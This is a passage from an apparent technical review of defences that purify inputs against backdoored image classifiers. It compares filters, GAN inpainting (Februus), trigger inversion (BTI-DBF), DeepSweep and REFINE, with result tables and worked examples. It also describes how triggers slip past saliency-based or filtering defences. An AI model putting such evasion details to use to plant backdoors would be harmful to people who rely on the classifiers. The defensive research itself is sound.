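| CIFAR-10 | 2.52% / 2.37% | 1.22% / 1.14% | 10.52% / 1.96% | 3.07% / 5.30% | 3.96% / 1.22% |
| GTSRB | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 12.12% / 7.47% | 0.03% / 0.05% | 3.67% / 0.50% |
| CelebA | 9.28% / 7.85% | 11.51% / 12.56% | 14.32% / 18.40% | 11.55% / 10.43% | 8.30% / 12.82% |

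Blended pictures were the hardest trigger for the variational filter to remove on all three colour datasets, but it removed blended noise almost completely from two of them, even though both triggers cover the whole image. This difference fits the linear example, since a real picture varies in the same directions as other photographs, while most of the variation in noise lies in other directions.

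The adversarial filter's generator only blends patterns into images and never warps them. Judging by the filter's results against WaNet, a warping attack, training on one kind of trigger carried over to another.

The CelebA figures look worse than they are. The classifier there is only about 79% accurate without any attack, and some of its ordinary mistakes happen to match the attacker's label. The loss of accuracy on triggered images, which measures recovery, gives a clearer picture:

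| Dataset | Patches | Blended noise | Blended pictures | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.63 / 4.86 | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.10 | 1.83 / 1.66 | 0.53 / 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.27 / 9.03 | 7.10 / 6.02 | 16.50 / 7.10 | 12.38 / 11.87 | 10.67 / 5.67 |
| GTSRB | 3.55 / 1.87 | 1.12 / 0.81 | 16.56 / 9.54 | 1.87 / 1.37 | 3.89 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 4.90 / 6.49 | 4.08 / 6.52 | 5.62 / 9.23 | 6.27 / 7.65 | 4.19 / 5.74 |

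With WaNet on CelebA, the variational filter lost 4.19 points on triggered images and 3.96 on clean ones, so nearly all of the loss came from reconstructing the images rather than from the trigger.

Clean accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, by 6.4 to 8.0 points with the variational filter and 4.3 to 5.6 with the adversarial one. On CelebA it fell by 3.2 to 4.6 and 3.7 to 6.5 points, respectively. On MNIST and GTSRB, neither filter lowered it by more than 0.6 points. The filters lowered accuracy about as much when the classifier had no backdoor and needed no filter, by 7.81 and 4.67 points on CIFAR-10.

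Do and colleagues conclude that the adversarial filter usually loses less accuracy on both kinds of image. This holds on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on CelebA the variational filter restored more true labels under all five attacks. The variational filter is also simpler to train.

One of their baselines, Neural Attention Distillation, retrains the classifier instead of filtering its input. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.9 points, and it worked as well against WaNet as the adversarial filter did. But patch attacks still succeeded 35.71% of the time, and accuracy on images with patch triggers fell by 41.68 points.

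In an all-target attack, every class is the attacker's target for some images. The main text reports that the filters also do well against these attacks, with CIFAR-10 and GTSRB as examples. The appendix adds MNIST, where patch attacks still succeeded 49.67% of the time after the variational filter and 19.31% after the adversarial one. The input-aware attack succeeded 63.58% and 23.90% of the time, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in these four cases, so tests on clean digits would not have revealed that the attacks still worked.

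### What the classification loss adds to the 2017 recipe

Both filters differ from the 2017 autoencoder in more than one way. To isolate the classification loss, Do and colleagues trained one filter on reconstruction distance alone, following *Neural Trojans*, and another on reconstruction distance plus classification loss. Neither had a KL term or a generator. Each cell gives the attack success rate for reconstruction alone, then with the classification loss:

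| Dataset | Patches | Blended pictures | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.29% / 2.47% | 1.81% / 1.29% | 1.14% / 0.96% | 1.66% / 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74% / 2.30% | 35.85% / 37.48% | 20.48% / 16.35% | 34.85% / 4.82% |
| GTSRB | 0.00% / 0.00% | 52.61% / 52.27% | 2.06% / 0.66% | 62.33% / 9.83% |
| CelebA | 9.98% / 8.62% | 73.63% / 59.39% | 15.09% / 11.95% | 76.49% / 15.21% |

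The classification loss made much more difference against WaNet than against the other attacks, where it had little effect. According to Do and colleagues, the loss stops the filter from producing an output that looks like the input but still harms the classifier. That explanation is incomplete, because the filter trains only on clean images, so the loss never directly penalises a surviving trigger.

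On GTSRB, reconstruction alone lowered clean accuracy by 10.73 points for the WaNet classifier and by at most 0.42 points for the classifiers with other backdoors. WaNet's backdoor responds to subtle distortions, so small errors in a rebuilt clean image may have been enough to activate it. The classification loss would penalize such errors whenever they changed the predicted label, and adding it reduced the drop in clean accuracy to 0.08 points.

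Against blended-picture triggers, the classification loss barely changed the results on either dataset, whereas adding the KL term cut the attack success rate from 37.48% to 10.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.27% to 12.12% on GTSRB.

The results in the patch column conflict with those in *TrojanZoo*, where a plain autoencoder left BadNets with a success rate of 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points. Here a plain autoencoder reduced the success rate of patch attacks to 2.74% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.23 points. The two studies used different autoencoders and different patch attacks, and filters C and D show that the design alone can move the attack success rate from 2.5% to 100%. Reconstruction can therefore do better against patches than it did in *TrojanZoo*, though that result shows how easily a defender can get the design wrong.

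### When the trigger hides too much of the picture

For the variational filter, strong blended noise has the same effect as large patches: the attack fails, but the true label is lost too. In the main tests the noise made up 10% of each triggered image, and Do and colleagues raised this to as much as 70% on CIFAR-10:

| Share of noise | Attack success rate (variational / adversarial) | Loss on triggered images (variational / adversarial) |
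|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22% / 1.14% | 7.10 / 6.02 |
| 30% | 1.44% / 1.33% | 27.57 / 39.50 |
| 50% | 0.74% / 7.00% | 67.33 / 72.30 |
| 70% | 0.22% / 31.41% | 80.80 / 80.70 |

In the last row, the classifier's accuracy is close to chance with either filter. The recovery figures also slightly overstate how well the filters work, because they include triggered images that belong to the target class.

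Strong triggers get through the adversarial filter more often than the variational one. With the largest patches, the attack success rate was 28.07% for the adversarial filter and 7.22% for the variational filter. Removing the limit on the generator's masks, which had kept the adversarial filter from training on triggers this large, did not help. The attack success rate was then 29.96% for the largest patches and 38.74% for the strongest noise. Restricting the total information, as the variational filter does, seems to be the more dependable protection against a trigger that dominates the image.

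### Comparing the labels before and after filtering

If the defender cannot recover the true label, they can still decline to classify the image. In Filtering-then-Contrasting, as Do and colleagues call this approach, the classifier labels both the original image and the filtered image. The system returns the label if the two agree and discards the input if they differ.

A classifier might label a clean picture of a dog "dog" before filtering and "cat" afterwards, because the filter has blurred the picture. Filtering alone would return "cat", a new mistake. A system that compares the two labels returns nothing, because they differ. Any label it does return is one the classifier gave to the untouched image, so the filter can never introduce a wrong label.

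Now suppose the dog image contains a trigger for "bird". The classifier labels it "bird" before filtering and "dog" afterwards. The second label is correct, but the system still discards the image because it can't distinguish this case from the previous one. To protect clean accuracy, the method therefore gives up recovering the true label.

Two error rates describe its performance: the share of clean images it discards and the share of triggered images it accepts. These are the ranges over the five attacks:

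| Dataset | Clean images discarded (variational / adversarial) | Triggered images accepted (variational / adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2–0.5% / 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–2.8% / 0.1–4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6–11.4% / 7.9–8.9% | 1.3–10.9% / 0.9–5.9% |
| GTSRB | 0.5–1.3% / 0.4–0.6% | 0.0–12.6% / 0.0–7.9% |
| CelebA | 16.4–18.9% / 16.5–21.0% | 8.3–14.3% / 7.7–18.7% |

Do and colleagues say that discarding clean images affects throughput but not accuracy, which is true if accuracy is measured only on the images that get an answer. With patches on CIFAR-10, the variational filter alone lowers clean accuracy by 7.70 points, and the comparison discards 11.00% of clean images. If the unfiltered classifier is right 95% of the time, these figures imply that it is right on about 96% to 98% of the remaining images. But if every discarded image counts as a failure, accuracy is lower than with the filter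 alone.

The exchange therefore suits the locked door, where a guard can check a rejected visitor, better than the stop sign.

The comparison is most useful against large triggers, where filtering recovers little in any case. With the largest patches, the version with the variational filter accepted about 7% of triggered images and discarded 14% of clean ones. With the strongest noise, it accepted 0.26% and discarded 11.57%. (The published table for blended noise has the headings of the two error rates the wrong way round, as the main results make clear.)

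The variational comparison also catches triggers that STRIP, an established detector, misses. STRIP superimposes other images on the input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes. This works when one trigger overrides any picture, which is not how the input-aware attack and WaNet behave. When Do and colleagues let STRIP discard 10% of clean images, it missed over 90% of the triggered images from these two attacks on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, the variational comparison missed about 4% of the triggered images while discarding around 11% of the clean ones.

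Kwon's de-trigger autoencoder relies on the same comparison of labels, which newer defences have developed further. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) suppresses and repaints one suspicious region at a time, checks whether the prediction changes, and then purifies only the regions where it did. This requires only the classifier's predictions, whereas Do and colleagues need labelled clean images and gradients to train their filter. *SemPurify* (2026) describes even a milder requirement, a clean subset for setting detection thresholds, as impractical under strict black-box conditions.

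Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, use the label predicted before filtering differently. Their filter is a single linear layer inside the classifier, and they train it against adversarial perturbations, much as the adversarial filter is trained against synthetic triggers. An early version required a guess at the attacker's target class and performed poorly when the guess was wrong. The later version uses the backdoored classifier's prediction as the guess, because that prediction is the attacker's label whenever an attack succeeds. In one variant, the prediction selects a filter layer trained for that class, so the system can try to remove the trigger and recover the true label where Filtering-then-Contrasting would discard the image.

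## What do GANs and learned image translators add?

An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error tends to produce blurry images. If several sharp versions of a patch are equally plausible, their average has the lowest expected error, and the average is smooth. A generative adversarial network (GAN) penalises blur directly. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real.

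Inpainting fills a missing region of an image from its surroundings. Image-to-image translation converts one kind of image into another, such as a triggered image into a clean one. Both need information about the trigger that a bottleneck doesn't, namely its location for inpainting and its effect on the image for translation.

### Cutting out the region that drives the prediction

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the backdoored classifier to locate the trigger. A trigger that overrides the rest of the picture must strongly influence the prediction, so a saliency method can show which part of the image is responsible.

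Their saliency method, GradCAM, works on the classifier's last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each feature appears. If y is the score of the predicted class, GradCAM gives each map aᵢ a weight:

αᵢ = average of ∂y/∂aᵢ over all positions in the map

A large weight means that more of this feature would raise the score. The heatmap is then

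heat = max(0, Σ αᵢ · aᵢ)

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Februus cuts out the region where the heat exceeds a threshold and puts a grey box there.

Suppose the grid has only four positions and the layer has two maps, one for the red border of a stop sign and one for a flower sticker. The weights here are invented:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border map, both signs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
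| Flower map, triggered sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Heat for "speed limit" (weights −0.2 and 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower map, clean sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat for "stop" (weights 0.5 and 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.7, Februus removes the sticker from the triggered sign. It also removes the piece of the clean sign's border that did most to identify the sign. The hottest point always has a value of 1 after rescaling, so Februus cuts something out of clean images too, likely part of the object.

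The threshold therefore matters a great deal. For each task, Doan and colleagues chose a single threshold that let Februus remove and refill the largest region possible while accuracy on held-out clean images fell by less than 2%. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. Measuring this accuracy requires some labelled images, although the GAN trains without labels.

### Training the GAN to fill the hole

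Leaving the grey box in place lowers accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generator G fills it. G trains on the images of the classifier's training set, with grey boxes of random size at random positions. A global discriminator examines the whole image, and a local one examines only the filled region, which encourages finer detail there. Each discriminator D minimises

mean D(filled) − mean D(real) + λ · mean (‖∇D‖ − 1)²

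The first two terms push scores down for filled images and up for real ones. The last term keeps the slope of D close to 1 at points between real and filled images, which stabilises training.

The generator minimises the average of

‖M · (G(x, M) − x)‖ − γ · [ D_global(x̃) + D_local(x̃) ]

Here M is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and x̃ is the filled image. The first part is the reconstruction error within the hole, and the second rewards a filling that looks real.

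Februus's generator receives only grey pixels where the trigger was, so none of the trigger can reach the output if the grey box covers all of it, whereas an autoencoder receives the trigger as input and may reproduce it. Februus fails when the box is in the wrong place, or when the generator does not restore the image content the classifier needs.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces of 170 people from VGGFace2. The triggers looked natural and covered only part of the image: a flower sticker, a Post-it note, a flag badge on a shirt and a facial tattoo. Without the defence, the attack succeeded every time.

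| Dataset | Attack success rate after | Clean accuracy before / after | Recovery accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% / 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German signs | 0.00% | 96.78% / 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian signs | 0.12% | 97.04% / 95.60% | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2 | 0.00% | 91.86% / 91.79% | 91.78% |

These losses are far smaller than those of the whole-image filters on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, Februus did better on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because, as in the example, it cuts out part of the sign when there is no trigger to remove.

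### Attacks designed to defeat Februus

Doan and colleagues also tried to break their own defence. On face images, using several triggers for one target or for different targets left the attack success rate at 0.04% or less, and splitting the trigger into pieces raised it only to 0.32%. A partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only on pictures of certain people, was harder to stop, with the defence reducing its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24% and giving a recovery accuracy of 83.61%.

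Large triggers mainly damage the restoration. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack success rate was only 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Accuracy started dropping once the note covered more than about 14% of the image.

An attacker who controls training can also try to hide the trigger from GradCAM. Doan and colleagues added a penalty on the heatmap of triggered images while training a backdoored classifier on Belgian traffic signs. A weak penalty had little effect on trigger removal. A strong one lowered clean accuracy and attack success, and the classifier's average confidence dropped below 20%, which a buyer could notice. Adding noise to the whole image at test time could mislead GradCAM, but noise strong enough to do so also stopped the trigger from working.

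These results suggest that an attacker cannot easily hide the trigger while keeping it effective. But the penalty is only one way to train such a classifier, and the defence's own designers tested it.

### Re-tests of Februus

Sun and colleagues re-tested Februus with the GANs that its designers had released. They replaced GradCAM with two newer variants, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, to make it work with more complex classifiers. These are their results for BadNets attacks, with clean accuracy first, then recovery accuracy and attack success rate:

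| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy without defence | With XGradCAM | With GradCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, ResNet50 | 95.5% | 65.5% / 89.5% / 5.8% | 63.1% / 89.4% / 5.9% |
| VGGFace2, VGG16 | 91.5% | 81.3% / 75.6% / 17.7% | 80.5% / 77.1% / 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.8% | 91.0% / 83.9% / 11.0% | 88.0% / 88.4% / 6.1% |

With ResNet50, the system recognised people about 25 percentage points more often when their photograph carried a trigger than when it did not. Cutting the most influential region out of a clean face removes the features that distinguish one person from another. The GAN cannot determine whose features to restore, so it may generate a plausible nose that doesn't match the person's own.

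The choice of saliency method made little difference on faces but a large one elsewhere. On German traffic signs, recovery accuracy was 50.9% with XGradCAM and 73.9% with GradCAM++. On CIFAR-10, against the input-aware attack, whose triggers are often scattered fragments, it was 29.9% with XGradCAM and 55.8% with GradCAM++.

The threshold may explain part of the disagreement with the original results. Sun and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in each setting and reported whichever gave the highest sum of clean and recovery accuracy. This gives Februus an advantage, because a real defender has no triggered images to use in choosing a threshold. But it also accepts losses on clean images that the original 2% rule would have forbidden. Under that rule, a defender using ResNet50 would have had to cut out less of each image and risk leaving more triggers in place.

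In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) also re-tested Februus, using a different pre-trained inpainting network. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Februus again did well, with an attack success rate of 2.22% and a loss of 2.68 points of clean accuracy. Against the same attack, clean accuracy fell from 97.14% to 65.27% on German traffic signs and from 73.23% to 34.03% on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. The substitute inpainter may have caused some of these losses, so they don't show how well the original GAN would have done.

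The failure against WaNet is easier to explain, because WaNet's trigger is a warp and leaves no patch to cut out. The attack still succeeded 49.55% of the time on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy dropped to 69.36%.

Do and colleagues found that Februus often removed areas without a trigger, but they had replaced its GAN with an inpainting routine from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. Their finding is therefore evidence about the saliency step, and their accuracy figures do not measure how well the GAN works.

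### Changing the style and keeping the content

Style transfer is a form of image translation that needs no estimate of the trigger's position. It keeps an image's content (the shapes of objects) and replaces its style (colours and textures) with that of another picture. *ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020) uses it to train a backdoored classifier to ignore style.

One defence takes a small set of clean, labelled images, about 1.67% the size of the original training set, and produces several restyled versions of each. It then continues training the classifier on the originals and the restyled versions together. All versions of a picture share only their content, so the classifier learns to rely on that. The attack success rate fell below 1% in all tests, which covered BadNets on traffic signs and another patch attack on faces. Blended triggers were outside the study's scope.

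ConFoc defends mainly by retraining the classifier. Restyling an image at test time is optional and would probably not be enough by itself, because a translator that preserves shapes will also preserve the outline of a square sticker.

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also argue for reporting accuracy on triggered images alongside the attack success rate, because an attacker can still exploit a trigger that only causes random errors.

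### Learning to undo an estimated trigger

Xu and colleagues' main proposal is to estimate what the trigger does and train a translator to reverse it. Estimating a trigger from the model is called trigger inversion. Older methods search for a trigger for each possible target class in turn and assume a formula for how it enters the image, such as blending. Xu and colleagues' method, BTI-DBF, avoids both by starting from the clean images the defender has. The version that purifies inputs is called BTI-DBF(P).

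The method treats the classifier as two parts. The convolutional layers turn an image x into features F(x), and the final layers h turn the features into a label. The defender first learns a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, by minimising

loss( h(m · F(x)), y ) − loss( h((1 − m) · F(x)), y )

over clean images x with labels y. The classifier should be right when it uses only the features that m keeps, and wrong when it uses only the rest. The defender treats the kept features as benign and the rest as suspect.

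Next, a generator G learns to turn clean images into triggered ones. It minimises

‖m · (F(x) − F(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) · (F(x) − F(G(x)))‖

subject to a limit on the difference between x and G(x). In other words, G looks for a small change to the image that leaves the benign features alone and moves the suspect ones as far as possible.

The purifier R then trains on pairs of images, with G(x) as the input and x as the target:

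−log p(y | R(G(x))) + ‖F(R(G(x))) − F(x)‖ + ‖R(G(x)) − x‖

The three terms penalise outputs that are misclassified or that differ from the original image in features or pixels. R also minimises the same expression with x in place of G(x), so that it learns to leave clean images unchanged. Without these clean-image terms, clean accuracy fell sharply.

The defender repeats the whole procedure five times. From the second round on, G searches for changes that still move the suspect features after R has processed the image. Repetition cut the success rate of BadNets from 16.27% to 1.23%. It also makes the method resemble Adversarial Input Filtering, where a generator supplies synthetic triggers for the purifier to remove, but G can alter the image in any way within the limit instead of only blending in a pattern.

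R is a U-Net, an autoencoder with skip connections like those that made Do and colleagues' filter D useless. R can use them because its training penalises copying any part of the synthetic trigger. They also help R preserve detail, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 to 5.4 points. But the architecture no longer limits what passes through, so the protection depends entirely on whether G has found the real trigger.

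The defender needs white-box access and labelled clean images. The main experiments used 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

### When the estimate is wrong

Xu and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% in all their tests. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BTI-DBF, re-tested it and found a different picture. These are the attack success rates after purification:

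| Attack | CIFAR-10, original test | CIFAR-10, re-test | ImageNet (100 classes), original test | ImageNet (50 classes), re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23% | 5.60% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| Blended | 1.00% | 61.52% | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| WaNet | 1.60% | 4.37% | 0.14% | 92.17% |
| Label-consistent | 1.11% | 88.92% | not tested | 73.81% |
| BATT (rotation) | not tested | 4.80% | not tested | 6.94% |

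The original test and the re-test share some authors, so it is less likely that the re-test simply misused the method, though Chen and colleagues were by then proposing a rival method. The attacks may also have differed despite their shared names. The original test used random noise at a strength of 10% as the Blended trigger, and the variational filter also removed noise triggers from CIFAR-10 and traffic signs much more easily than whole-picture triggers.

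Chen and colleagues compared the estimated triggers with the real ones for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF recovered and removed the BadNets pattern, but its estimate of the Blended trigger looked very different from the real one, and the purified image was poor.

Suppose, for example, that the real trigger brightens pixel 1 of a four-pixel image by 0.4, but G has learned to brighten pixel 4. R is trained on many pairs in which pixel 4 is too bright in the input and correct in the target, so it learns to darken pixel 4 when it appears too bright. None of these pairs requires a correction to pixel 1, and training on clean images teaches R to leave that pixel unchanged. R therefore leaves the real trigger in place, and it may darken a headlamp if one appears at pixel 4.

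Wrong estimates of this kind are common because even ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes chosen to cause mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that trigger inversion often finds these "pseudo-triggers", and that a purifier trained on them may damage useful features while leaving the backdoor largely intact.

*BAN* (2024) identifies a more specific weakness in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the mask m, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to keep more features until m is almost all ones and no suspect features are left. In the extreme case, the second term of the generator's objective disappears, and G can minimise the rest by returning the clean image unchanged. R, a U-Net, would then train on pairs of identical images and learn to copy its input, trigger included. *BAN* replaces the first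 step with its own way of separating the features and reports that the modified version overcomes the problem.

Triggers that cover the whole image may be particularly hard to separate from its content, though the evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues reduced the success rate of a faint chessboard trigger to 2.07%. However, *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a clean-label attack with a dense whole-image trigger, reports that the classifier did not consistently assign the images generated by BTI-DBF to any one class.

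A good estimate of the trigger can help a translator defend against BATT, which uses rotation as its trigger. Knowing what natural images look like doesn't help against a rotation, but BTI-DBF(P) learns from the classifier which changes matter, and it reduced BATT's success rate to 4.80% on CIFAR-10.

A defender with only clean images could not tell BTI-DBF(P)'s success against BATT from its failure against the label-consistent attack. In the CIFAR-10 re-test, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.59 points for the BATT classifier and 2.60 for the label-consistent one, but the attack success rates were 4.80% and 88.92% respectively. REFINE, Chen and colleagues' defence, also translates each image with a U-Net but does not estimate the trigger.

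## Can the classifier be made to accept heavily altered images?

The filters and translators described so far have to keep their output close to the original image, because the classifier learned from ordinary pictures and makes mistakes on distorted ones. This limits how thoroughly they can disrupt a trigger. DeepSweep and REFINE try to relax this limit. DeepSweep retrains the classifier on distorted images so that it tolerates them, much as ConFoc does with restyled ones. REFINE leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It trains a U-Net to rewrite each image beyond recognition and changes what the classifier's output labels mean.

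### DeepSweep: retraining on distorted images

In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) purify images with a sequence of standard image operations and no learned network. They collected 71 operations, including flips, blurs, compression and artificial fog, and searched for a combination that disarms triggers. They used three backdoored classifiers for the search and tested the result on five others.

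They first applied each operation alone to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per classifier. From the operations that kept clean accuracy above 70% on all three classifiers, they chose the six with the lowest attack success rates. One bends the image like a lens, three are median filters, one shrinks the image and pads the border, and one shifts, rotates and rescales it by random amounts. Even the best single operation, the random shift, rotation and rescaling, cut the average attack success rate only from 98.8% to 58.3%.

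Qiu and colleagues then applied all six operations in sequence to 10,000 clean images and trained each backdoored classifier on the results for five epochs (passes through the data). They then tried combinations of the six on triggered images. Two median filters followed by the random shift, rotation and rescaling stopped the most attacks, so the defender applies this combination to every incoming image.

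A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, here in a 5 × 5 window. A lone bright pixel on a dark background disappears, because 24 of the 25 values are dark. But at the centre of a 5 × 5 white square, which was the BadNets trigger in these tests, all 25 values are white, so the filter leaves that pixel unchanged. The random shift can still move the square, because it moves a CIFAR-10 image by up to five pixels in each direction. Li and colleagues found that a shift of two or three pixels could be enough to make an attack fail more than half the time.

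These are the results for all eight attacks. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces, and the first three rows are the attacks used in the search:

| Trigger and dataset | Clean accuracy before / after | Attack success rate before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark over the image, PubFig | 96.0% / 91.0% | 100.0% / 1.0% |
| Faint perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 81.0% | 98.5% / 18.0% |
| Small perturbation in a corner, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% / 82.5% | 99.0% / 8.0% |
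| Watermark over the image, CIFAR-10 | 83.0% / 78.5% | 100.0% / 4.5% |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 78.0% | 100.0% / 4.0% |
| Coloured square, PubFig | 95.5% / 87.0% | 100.0% / 1.5% |
| BadNets, German traffic signs | 96.0% / 90.5% | 98.5% / 3.5% |
| BadNets, all-target, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% / 76.5% | 67.0% / 2.0% |
| Average | 90.7% / 83.1% | 95.4% / 5.3% |

The operations worked at least as well on the five held-back attacks as on the three that Qiu and colleagues used to guide the search, so the operations were not merely fitted to those three. But the held-back triggers were broadly similar to the ones used in the search, and the tests left out triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a pair of glasses.

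Each percentage comes from only 200 images. A clean accuracy near 80% therefore has a sampling error of about five and a half points either way, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues also don't report recovery accuracy, although they want the system to correct the labels of triggered images.

### What the retraining contributes

The same operations do far more damage when the classifier has never seen distorted images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate:

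| Defence | Faint perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Corner perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% / 98.5% | 89.5% / 99.0% | 96.0% / 100.0% |
| Six operations on incoming images, no retraining | 61.0% / 42.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 40.0% / 36.0% |
| Retraining only | 78.5% / 39.0% | 80.0% / 11.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Retraining, then six operations | 79.0% / 20.5% | 80.5% / 8.0% | 84.0% / 1.0% |
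| Retraining, then three operations (DeepSweep) | 81.0% / 18.0% | 82.5% / 8.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

On PubFig, clean accuracy was 40.0% with the operations alone and 91.0% with the full method. Part of that gap arises because the full method applies three operations to incoming images instead of six. With six operations in both cases, retraining raised clean accuracy from 40.0% to 84.0%.

Retraining the classifier alone seems sufficient against the watermark, but it did not stop another trigger on the same faces, a coloured square, which still succeeded in up to 100% of cases. The full method, which also alters the incoming images, cut that to 1.5%.

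Even with a retrained classifier, DeepSweep lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points on average, slightly more than Do and colleagues' variational filter, which leaves the classifier unchanged. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has for retraining. *TARE* (2026) varied only the amount of clean data for a different defence, which prunes neurons from the classifier, and found that the reported loss of accuracy ranged over four points and could reach zero. DeepSweep used 10,000 clean images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and nearly as many as the whole PubFig training set.

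The comparison with simpler operations is clearer. ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image and pads it back to size, left an average clean accuracy of 83.7%, almost the same as DeepSweep's, but attacks still succeeded 50.2% of the time. Flipping every image gave an average clean accuracy of 82.8% and an attack success rate of 41.7%. On traffic signs, flipping cut clean accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, probably because the classifier has to distinguish left arrows from right ones.

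Later work suggests that the classifier may not need retraining if the series of transformations is well chosen. *Lite-BD* (2026) transforms images in several stages and leaves the classifier unmodified. On CIFAR-10, one version lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 86.5% under BadNets, with an attack success rate of 2.4% and a recovery accuracy of 91.1%. Under WaNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 88.6%, with a recovery accuracy of 87.7%. Recovery accuracy was only 42.8% under the SIG attack.

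An attacker who knows about DeepSweep could train the backdoor to survive shifts and blurs, as Li and colleagues did against ShrinkPad-like transformations. Qiu and colleagues expect the random amounts of shifting and rotation to make this difficult, but did not test whether they do.

### REFINE: rewriting images and permuting the labels

REFINE borrows its design from model reprogramming, which makes a trained network perform a new task by changing only its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the technique as an attack. It made ImageNet classifiers count squares or recognise handwritten digits by adding learned patterns to their inputs. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes the general recipe as an input map, followed by the unchanged network and then an output map.

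Chen and colleagues use this recipe to make the backdoored classifier perform its original task by a different route. For an image x, REFINE's output is

y = M(F(T(x)))

T is a trainable U-Net that rewrites the image, F is the frozen classifier, and M is a fixed permutation of the labels. The defender chooses M at random before training, making sure that no label maps to itself.

Suppose there are three classes and M changes the classifier's output from "cat" to "dog", from "dog" to "ship" and from "ship" to "cat". For a photograph of a dog to get the final label "dog", the U-Net must change it into an image that the classifier labels "cat".

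The U-Net trains on clean images without labels. The defender first runs each original image through the classifier and uses the predicted class as a pseudo-label. The cross-entropy loss is the variational filter's classification loss, with the pseudo-label in place of the true label and the permutation applied first. With invented probabilities for the dog photograph, in the order cat, dog, ship:

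| What the U-Net does | Classifier's output | After the permutation | Loss for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the photograph | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Rewrites it as a "cat" | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.90, 0.06 | 0.11 |

The permutation makes copying the image about the worst thing the U-Net can do. Without it, an exact copy would get every pseudo-label right, because the pseudo-label is the classifier's prediction for the original image. The trigger would then pass through, as it did with Do and colleagues' filter D.

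A contrastive loss makes rewritten images with the same pseudo-label resemble each other, and separates those with different ones. For a rewritten image x̃ᵢ, it averages the following over every other image x̃ₚ in the batch with the same pseudo-label:

−log [ exp(x̃ᵢ · x̃ₚ / τ) / Σ exp(x̃ᵢ · x̃ₐ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other images x̃ₐ in the batch, the dot product measures similarity, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose a rewritten image of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to another dog and 0.8 to a ship, the only other images in the batch. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.31. If the similarity to the ship falls to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.007. The U-Net minimises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times this loss, and changing λ from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference.

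### REFINE's results with and without the permutation

Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks. Two are new here: PhysicalBA, which trains the backdoor on transformed images so that it works in physical scenes, and Adaptive-Patch, which reduces the difference between poisoned and clean images inside the classifier. The CIFAR-10 results are below. The last column comes from a separate set of runs in which the U-Net trained without the permutation:

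| Attack | Clean accuracy before / after | Attack success rate with REFINE | Without the permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.24% / 90.43% | 0.78% | 70.76% |
| Blended | 91.04% / 89.85% | 1.73% | 75.30% |
| WaNet | 91.15% / 90.33% | 0.97% | 99.53% |
| PhysicalBA | 93.77% / 90.82% | 1.69% | 1.60% |
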